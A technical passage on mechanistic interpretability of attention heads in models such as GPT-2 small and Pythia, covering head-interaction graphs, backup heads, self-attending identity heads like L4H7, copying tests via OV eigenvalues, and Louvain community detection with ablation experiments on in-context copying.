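Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a report from Anthropic, put heads on the edges instead. Their nodes are features, directions in the residual stream that usually have a recognizable meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, rewrites the stream at each position as a sum of a few features plus an error. If feature f has direction v_f and strength a_f(i) at position i, the attention score is, apart from scaling, bias and error terms,

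score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) v_fᵀ(QKᵀ)v_g

Each term is a QK attribution. It gives the share of the score that comes from feature f at the attending position meeting feature g at the position under consideration. A second quantity, the head loading, divides an edge between two features in adjacent layers among the heads that carried it. For source feature s and target feature t, a head's loading is

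aₛ aₜ vₜᵀ(OVᵀ)vₛ × (attention from t's position to s's position)

The loadings identify the heads that moved the information, and the QK attributions help explain why those heads attended where they did.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward had attended to it partly because of features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed those features from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

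In another case, the model judged whether a banana is yellow or red. The edges from "banana" started from broadly similar features for both colours, but different heads carried them. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did when it didn't. A graph of features with no record of the heads would not have shown this difference. However, the method breaks down the score for each position without automatically showing which competing positions mattered.

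*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked upstream heads in GPT-2 small by how strongly they fed a given head on 100 IOI prompts. With layer 0 excluded, the highest-ranked previous-token head had a median rank of fourth among the inputs to induction heads, consistent with the known circuit. With layer 0 included, the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L0H10 ranked highest, even on prompts with no repeated name, because they write at every position. A head can therefore look like a hub because it has strong edges on almost any text, without contributing anything specific to the task.

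### Cost, prompts and backup heads

| Method | Node | Edge | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Head, neuron or embedding matrix | Coupling between two components' weights | None |
| Rocchetti | Head or MLP | Change in a later output after zeroing an earlier component, relays included | One per component and text, plus a clean run |
| Path patching | Head | Direct effect of one head on another | One per sender and text, plus one per pair to follow the effect to the logits |
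| Franco and colleagues | Component at one token position | Signal that helped cause an act of attention | One per text |
| Kamath and colleagues | Feature at one token position | Influence of one feature on another, divided among heads | One traced run per text, after training the autoencoders |

Tracing the effect of every pair of heads in GPT-2 small through to the logits takes 9,504 runs per prompt, or 28,512 if the channels are tested separately. Testing them separately on 100 prompts takes nearly three million short runs, which is feasible for such a small model. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads, and Pythia-6.9B has 507,904 pairs. Wang's map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card, including the pairs of MLP neurons.

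More computing does less to solve the problem of choosing prompts. Franco and colleagues found that IOI prompts fall into clusters with different circuits. In GPT-2 small the circuit depended heavily on the order of the two names, and in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller details of wording. Across languages, the models reused components, but the signals between them often differed. An average over prompts may therefore combine several different graphs into one that matches none of them. A graph from a single prompt may contain hubs that disappear when the wording changes.

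Backup heads make ablation misleading even on a fixed set of prompts. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, this margin changed by only 0.28 because the eight backup name movers compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates the compensation by subtraction. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit difference directly but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for about 0.3.

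Backup heads can distort a graph of heads in two ways. When two heads supply a later head with the same information, removing either one may have little effect, so neither gets an edge. Removing a name mover from layer 9 can also change the backups in layers 10 and 11, which creates edges to heads that matter little in the intact model. The same problem probably affected Anthropic's experiment on "Aunt Sally". Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get their result, but needed fewer than half as many once they froze the attention patterns of the other heads.

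Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

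The search needs only two evaluations per candidate head plus two shared ones, or 284 in GPT-2 small. But you have to know which heads to remove first. The model has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, so repeating the search for each set would take about 138 million evaluations. Weight scores avoid this problem because the score for one pair of heads doesn't depend on what other heads do, but they can't show which of two redundant heads the model is using.

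### Whether the two kinds of graph agree

No published study appears to have scored every pair of heads in one model both from the weights and by intervention, and then compared the edges. The closest is *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compares weights with activity. Its weight score is the size of the product of two heads' matrices, summed over the three channels, without the division that would turn it into a composition score. Its activity score is the correlation between the sizes of two heads' outputs, measured over 100,000 tokens of text for GPT-2 small. The main version of this score first removes the part of each head's activity that follows the size of the residual stream, which all heads share.

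Across all earlier–later pairs in GPT-2 small, the two scores had a correlation of −0.03. Within both the middle and the late third of the network, the correlation was 0.20, a modest relation that is not visible in the overall figure. Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, also had an overall correlation of zero, but the correlation was 0.40 in the early third and −0.07 in the late third.

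These numbers suggest that the weights predict activity poorly, but they are weak evidence about causal edges. Two heads can be active on the same tokens because both respond to the same earlier component. What one head writes can also depend on another head without the sizes of their outputs being correlated. Because the weight score isn't normalized, heads with large matrices score highly even when their subspaces match poorly.

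Some narrower evidence is more favourable. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) computed a version of the composition score for links into five selected heads in each of four models. The layers with higher scores were broadly those where patching had larger effects, but this doesn't show that the right pairs of heads scored highest. Merullo and colleagues tested individual links by deleting pieces of the S-inhibition heads, but only within a circuit that earlier interventions had mapped. Wang's main ablation removes a whole community of heads at once, so it can't confirm any single edge.

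A full comparison on GPT-2 small would take a manageable amount of compute. It would need path patching on varied text, with pairs of heads grouped by the number of layers between them so that depth alone could not produce agreement.

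## What identity and copying heads add to the residual stream

L4H7 is a hub in the projection-kernel graph because its value matrix reads directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output matrix writes to directions that many later heads read. From this pattern, Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that L4H7 might attend from each position to itself and pass on what it reads there. When they measured this self-attention, L4H7 had the sixth-highest score of the 144 heads. They call such a head an identity head, and cite a 2024 paper by Gopalani, Lubana and Hu on transformers that learn to fill in missing matrix entries for the term.

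In an identity head, each position attends only to itself, so the head moves no information between positions, which is odd for an attention head. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that identity heads are widely known but have been studied less than previous-token or induction heads, perhaps because they look simple.

"Identity" describes the head's attention pattern, which is close to an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It doesn't describe the head's output, which depends on the OV matrix and can transform the vector the head reads in almost any way.

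### Self-attending, copying and preserving

A head is self-attending if its tokens attend mostly to their own positions. The test is to run the model on some text and average aᵢᵢ, the diagonal entries of the head's attention pattern.

A head is copying if it raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. Write N for its OV matrix, E for the token-embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix. Their product is a token-to-token matrix:

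T = UNE

The entry of T in row t and column s is the amount by which full attention to token s raises the logit of token t, counting only the direct path from the embedding through this head to the output. In GPT-2, T has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize such matrices by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens, which might cover all plural words or the different ways of capitalizing one word, raises the logits of that same combination. Because N has rank at most 64, T has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. These are also the eigenvalues of the small matrix VᵀEUO, which is quick to compute.

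A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads had the mostly positive eigenvalues that copying requires. They warn, however, that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with the rows of T separated by a semicolon:

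T = [−1 −3; 2 4]

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. One can also inspect the diagonal directly, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's.

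Removing heads tests whether they affect the model's behaviour. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified 150 copying heads among the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL from the weights alone. Removing them reduced accuracy on a copying task from 0.99 to 0.69, while removing random heads left it at 0.99. Removing the 133 heads identified for name copying reduced accuracy on that task from 0.76 to zero, while removing random heads reduced it to 0.65. The heads identified from the weights therefore do matter for copying, though the model could still copy most tokens without the 150 copying heads.

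A head preserves a subspace if its OV matrix multiplies every vector there by roughly the same number c. No head can do this for the whole stream, since N has rank at most 64. The natural place to look is the subspace that the head writes to. Any vector in it has the form Oz, and since N = OVᵀ,

N(Oz) = O(VᵀO)z

The 64 × 64 matrix VᵀO therefore fully describes how N acts on vectors in the head's output subspace. If VᵀO is close to c times the identity, the head maps any vector in that subspace to about c times itself.

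None of these properties guarantees another. A head's attention depends on its query and key matrices, which share no weights with its value and output matrices. Name movers, for example, copy while attending to other positions. L10H7 has an induction-like attention pattern (it scores 0.367 on Yamagiwa and colleagues' test), but it lowers the logit of the token it attends to. A head can also preserve directions that encode position without copying any token.

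In GPT-2, preserving is closer to copying than in many models, because GPT-2 uses the same weights to embed and unembed tokens. If N multiplied everything in some subspace by a positive number and mapped everything perpendicular to it to zero, every token whose embedding had a nonzero component in that subspace would raise its own logit. But copying doesn't require preserving. N could also rotate each vector in the subspace by 60 degrees, and each token would still raise its own logit, but by half as much.

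The token-to-token test also captures only part of what a layer 4 head can do, because it assumes that the head reads raw token embeddings and that its output goes straight to the logits. By layer 4, the residual stream also contains the outputs of four earlier layers of heads and MLPs, and if L4H7 is a hub, its main effect should be on later heads. VᵀO is therefore more informative than T for L4H7.

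### How a self-attending head changes the stream

Suppose a head attends only to its own position everywhere, so that aᵢᵢ = 1. Its output at position i is Nxᵢ, and adding it to the stream gives

xᵢ + Nxᵢ = (I + N)xᵢ

The head applies the same linear map at every position. This map has rank at most 64, so the head changes the stream only within its output subspace and leaves the remaining 704 dimensions unchanged. In a real model, layer normalization rescales xᵢ before it reaches the head, so the size of the change relative to xᵢ varies.

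A stream of two dimensions is enough to show how much such a map can do. Let x = (3, 1).

| Effect | N | New stream | Nonzero eigenvalue of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies the first direction | [1 0; 0 0] | (6, 1) | 1 |
| Erases the first direction | [−1 0; 0 0] | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Adds the first direction to the second | [0 0; 1 0] | (3, 4) | None |
| Moves the first direction into the second | [−1 0; 1 0] | (0, 4) | −1 |

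All four heads have the same attention pattern and read the same direction. A later head that reads the first direction receives 6 from the residual stream after the amplifier and 0 after the eraser. The third head re-encodes information, so a later head that reads only the second direction can pick up a value that was stored in the first. The third head's eigenvalues are all zero, so an eigenvalue test would miss it.

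The stream at position i is a sum of earlier writes, so the map applies to each of them, and an earlier head's write wᵢ becomes (I + N)wᵢ. Elhage and colleagues' virtual heads lead to the same result, since multiplying an earlier head's attention pattern by an identity pattern leaves it unchanged. A self-attending head therefore changes the information that all earlier heads wrote to a position, but not which positions that information came from.

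A self-attending head transforms only what is in the residual stream when it runs. If nothing were added to the stream afterwards, the head would be redundant, because a later head that reads through a matrix R could learn to read through R(I + N) instead. But if L4H7 erases a direction, a head in layer 5 can write a new value there, and a head in layer 6 can read the new value alone. Without the erasure, the layer 6 head would read the sum of the old and new values and could not separate them.

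Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons may delete information from the residual stream, freeing dimensions for reuse. These heads attend mostly to the present token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices. The neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. Elhage and colleagues caution that these components may delete information only under certain conditions.

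Erasing a token's embedding is also useful in GPT-2 because the embedding and unembedding share weights. If a token's embedding remains in the stream until the end, it tends to raise that token's logit. English words seldom repeat immediately, so some component has to cancel or outweigh this effect. A self-attending head with negative eigenvalues or an MLP could do so.

Few heads attend only to themselves. In general, the output at position i has two parts:

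output(i) = aᵢᵢNxᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ aᵢⱼNxⱼ

The first part is the linear map described above, scaled down by aᵢᵢ. The second part brings in information from other positions. Both pass through the same OV matrix. L4H7's average aᵢᵢ in the test below is 0.358. At that value, the OV matrix would need an eigenvalue of about −2.8 to erase a direction completely, and the head would also subtract 1.8 times a weighted average of the values in that direction at the other positions it attends to.

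### How strongly the identity heads attend to themselves

Yamagiwa and colleagues randomly sampled 100 tokens from roughly the first 20,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary, which tend to be the more frequent ones, and repeated them to make a sequence of 200. They built 128 such sequences and computed each head's identity score by averaging the diagonal of its attention pattern. The ten heads with the highest scores were labeled "identity heads". They used the same sequences for the duplicate-token score, which measures attention to a token's earlier copy.

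| Head | Identity score | Duplicate-token score |
|---|---|---|
| L0H3 | 0.966 | At most 0.023 |
| L0H1 | 0.918 | 0.133 |
| L1H11 | 0.900 | 0.030 |
| L0H4 | 0.826 | At most 0.023 |
| L0H5 | 0.639 | 0.703 |
| L4H7 | 0.358 | At most 0.023 |
| L0H10 | 0.235 | At most 0.023 |
| L3H2 | 0.197 | At most 0.023 |
| L3H6 | 0.192 | At most 0.023 |
| L3H0 | 0.163 | 0.660 |

The label covers very different heads. In L0H3, each token attends almost entirely to itself, while in L3H2, each token gives the previous token twice as much attention as itself. L4H7 ranks sixth, and its tokens send nearly two-thirds of their attention elsewhere. Their self-attention is still far above chance, since a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200)/200, or about 0.03.

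L4H7 could average 0.358 by putting about a third of its attention on the current token at every position, or by attending only to the current token at a third of the positions and to other tokens at the rest. In the second case, it would apply its map only to certain tokens. The scores also don't show where the other 64% of its attention goes. Attention heads often attend heavily to the first token of a text. If L4H7 does this too, the rest of its output may be nearly the same vector every time.

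The repeated tokens complicate the scores because every token in the second half of a sequence has a copy 100 positions earlier, and a head that attends to matching tokens will attend to both the current token and the copy. L0H5's two scores add up to more than one, so they can't be averages over the same positions. Presumably the duplicate-token score covers only the second half, where the copies exist. L0H5's average attention to the current token there can then be at most 1 − 0.703 = 0.297. For the overall average to reach 0.639, the average in the first half must be at least 0.98. L0H5 would therefore attend almost entirely to the current token in text without repeats, and mainly to the earlier copy when there is one.

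L0H1 has the same two roles, with the emphasis reversed. By the same calculation, it puts between 0.84 and 0.87 of its attention on the current token even when an earlier copy is available. Wang and colleagues nevertheless classed it as a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit.

L0H3, L0H1 and L0H4 must use position, because their identity scores are all above 0.75. The stream in layer 0 contains only token and position embeddings, so a head that ignored position could not distinguish a token from its copy. In the second half, it would have to divide its attention equally between them, and its identity score could not exceed (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

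Very little of L4H7's attention goes to exact copies, so they don't explain its modest score. But random tokens are a poor sample of a layer 4 head's normal input, and the choice of text can change a head's score a lot. On these sequences, the induction heads L5H1 and L5H5 have almost equal induction scores, 0.936 and 0.927. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) varied how many tokens in a row matched before the one to be copied. With a single matching token, L5H1 scored below 0.3 and L5H5 about 0.7. L5H1 rose above 0.7 only with longer matches. In a string of 100 repeated tokens, the match is always longer than one token after the first token. L4H7's identity score on ordinary prose could differ just as much from the 0.358 it gets on random tokens.

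### Whether L4H7 relays information

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose that L4H7 is a relay that picks up earlier heads' outputs at its own position and writes the result where later heads will read it. They predicted the head's self-attending behaviour from its place in the graph before measuring it, which supports the proposal. The measurement only partly supports the prediction, though, because much of the head's attention goes elsewhere.

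They also question their own proposal, because the residual stream already carries information forward. A later head can read the original directly, so it is unclear what a relay would add.

The objection is decisive against a relay that only repeats what it reads, except that repeating a signal also strengthens it. The objection is weaker if L4H7 re-encodes information, as the third head does in the two-dimensional example. Earlier heads might write to directions that later heads don't read, and L4H7 might connect the two. The weights could show whether this happens. Let W be an earlier head's OV matrix and R the matrix through which a later head reads. RW describes the direct link between them, and RNW describes the link through L4H7. If L4H7 re-encodes information, RNW should be large for many pairs of heads whose RW is small. If RW is also large for the pairs with large RNW, L4H7 is at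 most adjusting the strength of signals that would arrive anyway.

The projection kernel can't settle this because it scores L4H7's input and output subspaces separately. It compares the input subspace with what earlier heads write and the output subspace with what later heads read, but it doesn't involve the map from input to output. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank heads by two sums of PK values. A head's inlet score adds up the values for the earlier heads that match it best, and its outlet score adds up the values for the later heads for which it is the best-matching source. Neither score would be lower for L4H7 if what it writes to the directions that later heads use didn't depend on what it reads from earlier heads.

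The composition score can't settle the question either, because it ignores sign. Wang proves that the score for a reading matrix R and a writing matrix W depends only on RᵀR and WWᵀ. Replacing N with −N leaves both NᵀN and NNᵀ unchanged. An amplifier and an eraser with the same directions and strengths therefore have identical scores with every other head under either measure, so a head that deletes what earlier heads wrote would look as much like a hub as one that passes it on.

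Self-attending heads are also not always hubs. L0H3 has the highest identity score, but it isn't among the top ten heads by outlet score in any of the three channels. L0H1, L0H4, L1H11 and L3H0 are, so identity and outlet scores may be associated. Five of the ten identity heads are in layer 0 and have no earlier heads to read from, so they can't show the inlet half of the relay pattern. Among the other five, only L4H7 reaches the top ten for inlet scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether L4H7 is a special case.

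*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* describes L4H7 differently, as a "weak/non-standard duplicate token head". The paper trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's attention output and estimated from the weights how much each head contributes to each feature. For every head in GPT-2 small, an annotator examined the ten features that depended most on it. The paper classifies L0H5 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads based on nine and eight of their ten features, respectively.

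This seems to conflict with L4H7's duplicate-token score of at most 0.023. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* acknowledges that the method is rough, since it uses only ten features and the ranking is imperfect. The paper also found more than one kind of task among the top features of about 90% of heads, so a single label may not describe L4H7 well.

The two results may still be compatible. L4H7 could be a relay, attending to its own position and reading what L0H1, L0H5 or L3H0 had already written there about an earlier copy. Features that signal a duplicate would then depend on L4H7 even though it never attended to the copy. Alternatively, L4H7 might attend to earlier tokens that are related to the current one but not identical. HeadVis, a tool for exploring attention heads described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, shows that some "fuzzy" induction is ordinary induction applied to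 features, so the same token need not recur. A fuzzy duplicate-token head would attend to related words in real text, but a sequence of random tokens would contain few of them.

If L4H7 relays the duplicate signal, deleting the outputs of L0H1, L0H5 and L3H0 at its own position should remove the signal from its output. If L4H7 instead finds related words itself, much of the signal should remain, and it should attend to those words in real text.

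### An experiment on L4H7

The simplest test requires only ordinary runs of the model. At each position i, it compares the part of the stream that lies in L4H7's output subspace with aᵢᵢNxᵢ, the part of the head's output that comes from position i itself. If the two usually point the same way, L4H7 is amplifying what is already there. If they usually point in opposite directions, it is erasing what is there. If they are close to perpendicular, it is writing something different into that subspace, as a re-encoding relay would.

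The next step is to ablate the two parts of the head's output separately. Replacing aᵢᵢNxᵢ with its average over a dataset removes what the head reads from the current position and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing the other part removes what the head brings from other positions. The relay hypothesis predicts that the first replacement causes most of the damage.

Another test is to make each position in L4H7 attend only to itself. Setting aᵢᵢ to 1 would multiply the self-attending part of the head's output by about 2.8 on average, so it is fairer to fix aᵢᵢ at its usual average and set the other attention weights to 0. If the model performs as well as before, a fixed linear map can replace the head. If it performs worse, the variation in aᵢᵢ or the attention to other positions must matter. Letting aᵢᵢ vary normally while keeping the other weights at 0 would show which.

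| Account of L4H7 | Self-attending part of its output | What should undo the damage from removing that part |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Points the same way as the stream in those directions | Scaling up those directions by hand |
| Eraser | Points the opposite way | Deleting those directions by hand |
| Re-encoding relay | Roughly perpendicular | Adding Nxᵢ back at a fixed strength |
| Duplicate-token head | Contributes little | Little damage to undo; removing the other part should hurt predictions that depend on repeated or related words |

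The other eleven heads in layer 4 are natural controls for judging a drop in performance, because each can write to the same later heads. Their outputs should also be similar in size to L4H7's, since replacing a large output usually does more damage whatever it contains. L4H11 should be treated separately because it is a strong previous-token head with many outgoing links of its own. The controls' attention should also be forced onto the diagonal, in case the model tolerates this for almost any head. L3H0, L3H2 and L3H6, the only other identity heads beyond layer 1, would make a second set of controls to test whether L4H7's effects are typical of partly self-attending heads in the middle of the model.

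The experiment should also measure how L4H7 affects later heads. Its strongest outgoing matches are with later heads' key matrices, so removing it should change where those heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses two kinds of ablation that can separate this effect from others. Full ablation zeroes a head's output. Pattern-preserving ablation records every head's attention weights in an intact run, then removes the head and makes the others reuse those weights, so later heads can change what they move but not where they attend. For the heads in that study, the two methods gave similar results. If L4H7 matters through later heads' keys, full ablation should do clearly more damage than pattern-preserving ablation.

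Path-by-path ablation can also test whether L4H7 is a relay. *Copy Suppression* (2023) used it on L10H7 and found that most of that head's effect on the model's loss comes through its direct path to the logits. If L4H7 is a relay, most of its effect should instead pass through later heads, especially those for which it is the best-matching source.

Removing L4H7 may have little effect even if the head does something important. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed attention heads that seemed to help models interpret ambiguous words. This reliably reduced performance in a model with 14 million parameters. In a model with 410 million, the average effect was very small, and removing heads in the best-performing layer had no effect, which suggests that heads in the larger model overlap in function. GPT-2 small is between the two in size, with about 124 million parameters. If removing L4H7 alone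 changes little, the next step is to remove it together with the heads whose outputs are most similar to its own and compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects.

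## How the head graph divides into communities

Removing a single head reveals little if other heads can compensate for it. To find heads worth removing together, a researcher can divide the interaction graph into communities, which are groups of heads with more edges among themselves than expected from each head's total number of edges. Wang divided GPT-2 small's graph this way, then disabled one community in the running model.

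### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

The usual score for a division is modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the weight of the links inside communities with the weight expected by chance:

Q = (1/2W) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between heads i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of head i's links, and W is the total weight of all links. The last factor is 1 if the two heads are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2W is the expected weight between the two heads if links connected heads at random but each head kept its total weight.

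Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all. If each triangle is a community, six of the seven links, or 0.857, fall inside a community. Each triangle has half of all the link ends, so we would expect half of the links to fall inside a community by chance. Q is therefore 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. If all six nodes are in one community, Q is zero.

Even a small graph has far too many possible divisions to check them all. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed a fast shortcut, now called the Louvain algorithm:

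1. Put every node in a community of its own.
2. Go through the nodes in random order. Move each one into the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, or leave it where it is if no move raises Q.
3. Repeat these passes until no single move raises Q.
4. Turn each community into one node. Add up the links between communities, and keep the links inside a community as a loop on its node.
5. Return to step 2 with the new, smaller graph, and stop when no further move raises Q.

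When a node i on its own joins community C, Q changes by

ΔQ = (kᵢ,C − kᵢK_C/2W) / W

where kᵢ,C is the weight of the node's links into C, and K_C is the sum of the members' total weights. A node with many links therefore needs many links into a community before joining it raises Q.

*Community as a Vague Operator* (2022) describes the algorithm as greedy because it takes the best available move at each step. It can stop at a division that isn't the best overall, and the result depends on the order of the nodes, so researchers usually run it with several random seeds.

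### Five communities in GPT-2 small

Wang starts from the 1,051 selected edges and ignores their direction. Two heads have a link if at least one of the three channels between them has an edge, and the link's weight is the number of channels that do, from 1 to 3. Wang does not use the coupling strength after this. The result is 717 links, of which 391 have an edge in one channel, 318 in two and only 8 in all three. The links join 133 heads into one connected graph, and the other 11 heads have no links.

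Louvain divides the 133 heads into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19. With ten seeds, it produced five communities nine times and six once. Wang compared the divisions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index between the first division and each of the other nine averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.67. Most of the grouping is therefore stable, though some heads move between communities.

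Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers, which Wang describes as a vertical organization. This rules out communities that are simply blocks of neighbouring layers, but it is weaker evidence of vertical organization than it may seem, because 19 heads drawn at random from the model would fall in about ten layers on average. The formula for Q also favours vertical communities. Heads in the same layer can never have a link, yet kᵢkⱼ/2W gives them a positive expected weight, so every same-layer pair inside a community lowers Q. The version of modularity for directed graphs would still give a positive expected weight to links between heads in the same middle layer. A better baseline would allow only links between different layers.

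The overall score, a Q of 0.283, doesn't show much either. *Faster unfolding of communities* (2015) says modularity remains popular "even though it is flawed". One flaw is that random graphs also score well above zero, because a search over many divisions will find one that happens to put more links inside communities than expected. A standard approximation gives roughly 0.27 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 equally weighted links. Testing whether 0.283 is high would require comparing it with scores from shuffled versions of Wang's graph that preserve each head's total and the layer restriction.

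The positions of heads with known functions are better evidence. All five induction heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10) fall in the community of 30 heads with every seed. If they were placed at random among the 133 heads, the chance of all five landing in the same community would be about 0.2%. The community of 30 also contains the previous-token head L4H11 and two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, which have high induction scores as well. The third name mover, L10H0, is outside this community with every seed.

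### Disabling the induction community

Wang next tested whether this community carries out in-context copying. Each of the 32 prompts has a start marker, 128 random tokens and an exact copy of those tokens. The model can't predict the random tokens the first time, but it can copy them the second time. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token, falls from 12.61 nats on the original tokens to 0.21 on the copy. The difference, 12.40 nats, is the copying gain.

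Wang disabled a head by freezing its attention-weighted average of values at the mean over all prompts and positions. For comparison, Wang froze five random sets of heads with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads frozen | Number | Copying gain lost | Median loss in random sets | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
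| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 nats |
| The other 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 nats |
| All members except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

Much of the contrast between 94.7% and 1.9% comes from the five induction heads, which could also be found by testing heads one at a time. Freezing the other 25 members is a better test of the community. It removes 72.9% of the gain while the induction heads are still working, so the community does include other heads that copying depends on.

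Freezing L4H11 alone causes a loss of only 1.9%, despite its strong links to the induction heads. Freezing the other 24 members causes a loss of 13.5%, which is not exceptional, since freezing one of the random comparison sets caused a loss of 36.1%. Freezing all 25 causes a far larger loss than these two combined, so L4H11 and some of the other 24 must be able to replace one another. The most likely explanation is that several heads can pass the identity of the previous token to the induction heads, although Wang did not test this.

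The induction heads and the other 25 members show the opposite pattern. The losses from removing each group separately add up to 133.7% of the gain. One would expect this if one group supplies the other, because removing either would then stop the copying. But 39% of the gain survives without the five induction heads, so other heads must also be able to copy. L9H6 and L9H9 are plausible candidates.

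The experiment doesn't show that community detection was needed. Wang could instead have frozen the 25 heads with the strongest edges to the induction heads. If that did as much damage, a simple ranking of edges would work as well as Louvain. The experiment also covers only one community and one ability, and the functions of the other four communities are unknown.

Some of the supporting components also belong to no community of heads, because the graph leaves out MLPs. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's MLP neurons by their coupling into the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. This removed 19.5% of the copying gain, while freezing random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%.

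### Larger models

Wang repeated the experiment on other models with a second kind of control, the same number of heads chosen from outside the community without regard to layer.

| Model | Heads in community | Top five induction heads frozen | Community without its induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Control from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
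| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest evidence of redundancy. Freezing its five strongest induction heads hardly affects copying, but freezing the other 42 heads in their community removes three-quarters of the gain. Neither kind of control removes more than 2% of that gain.

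The results for GPT-2 large are harder to interpret. A loss above 100% means that the model predicts the copied block worse than the original one. Freezing the community also adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, so it badly damages the model in general rather than just its ability to copy.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds 43% of all heads and more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. Those layers don't have enough other heads for a separate layer-matched control, so half of the control heads are community members, and the control does nearly as much damage as the community itself. The control from outside the community removes only 2.9%, but it can't match the community layer by layer. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of belonging to the community from that of being in certain layers. A community this large also does little to narrow the search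 for the heads responsible.

Wang treats GPT-Neo-125M as a caveat because freezing random heads destroyed most of its copying too.

### Communities based on activity

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) grouped heads by how their activity varies over time. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step while models answered ten school mathematics problems. For each pair of heads, they computed two scores from the output sizes at consecutive steps.

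The preservation score for two heads is the smallest of four mutual informations, one for each pairing of a current size with a next size. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, so the score is high when each head's current size predicts both its own next size and the other head's. The composition score measures the information about the two next sizes together that you can get only by knowing both current sizes. Neither score has a direction, so both produce undirected graphs, and heads in the same layer can be linked.

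In these graphs, preservation-oriented interactions were generally more modular. Composition-oriented interactions had higher global efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of heads, so short paths connect most of the graph. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues had found the same contrast with similar scores, which they call redundancy and synergy, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). They also found that adding noise to the most redundant quarter of heads hurt mathematical performance less than adding it to random heads.

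"Preservation" here doesn't mean that a head's OV matrix leaves part of the residual stream unchanged, and an identity head need not score highly. The greater modularity may also come partly from the score itself. If head A's activity closely follows B's and B's closely follows C's, then A's will often follow C's, and such triangles form communities. Zhang and colleagues do not use the graphs as main evidence because the results depend on how one builds and draws them. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) also explains that decomposing the information in all heads at once is intractable, so the analysis covers only pairs and can miss anything that requires three or more heads.

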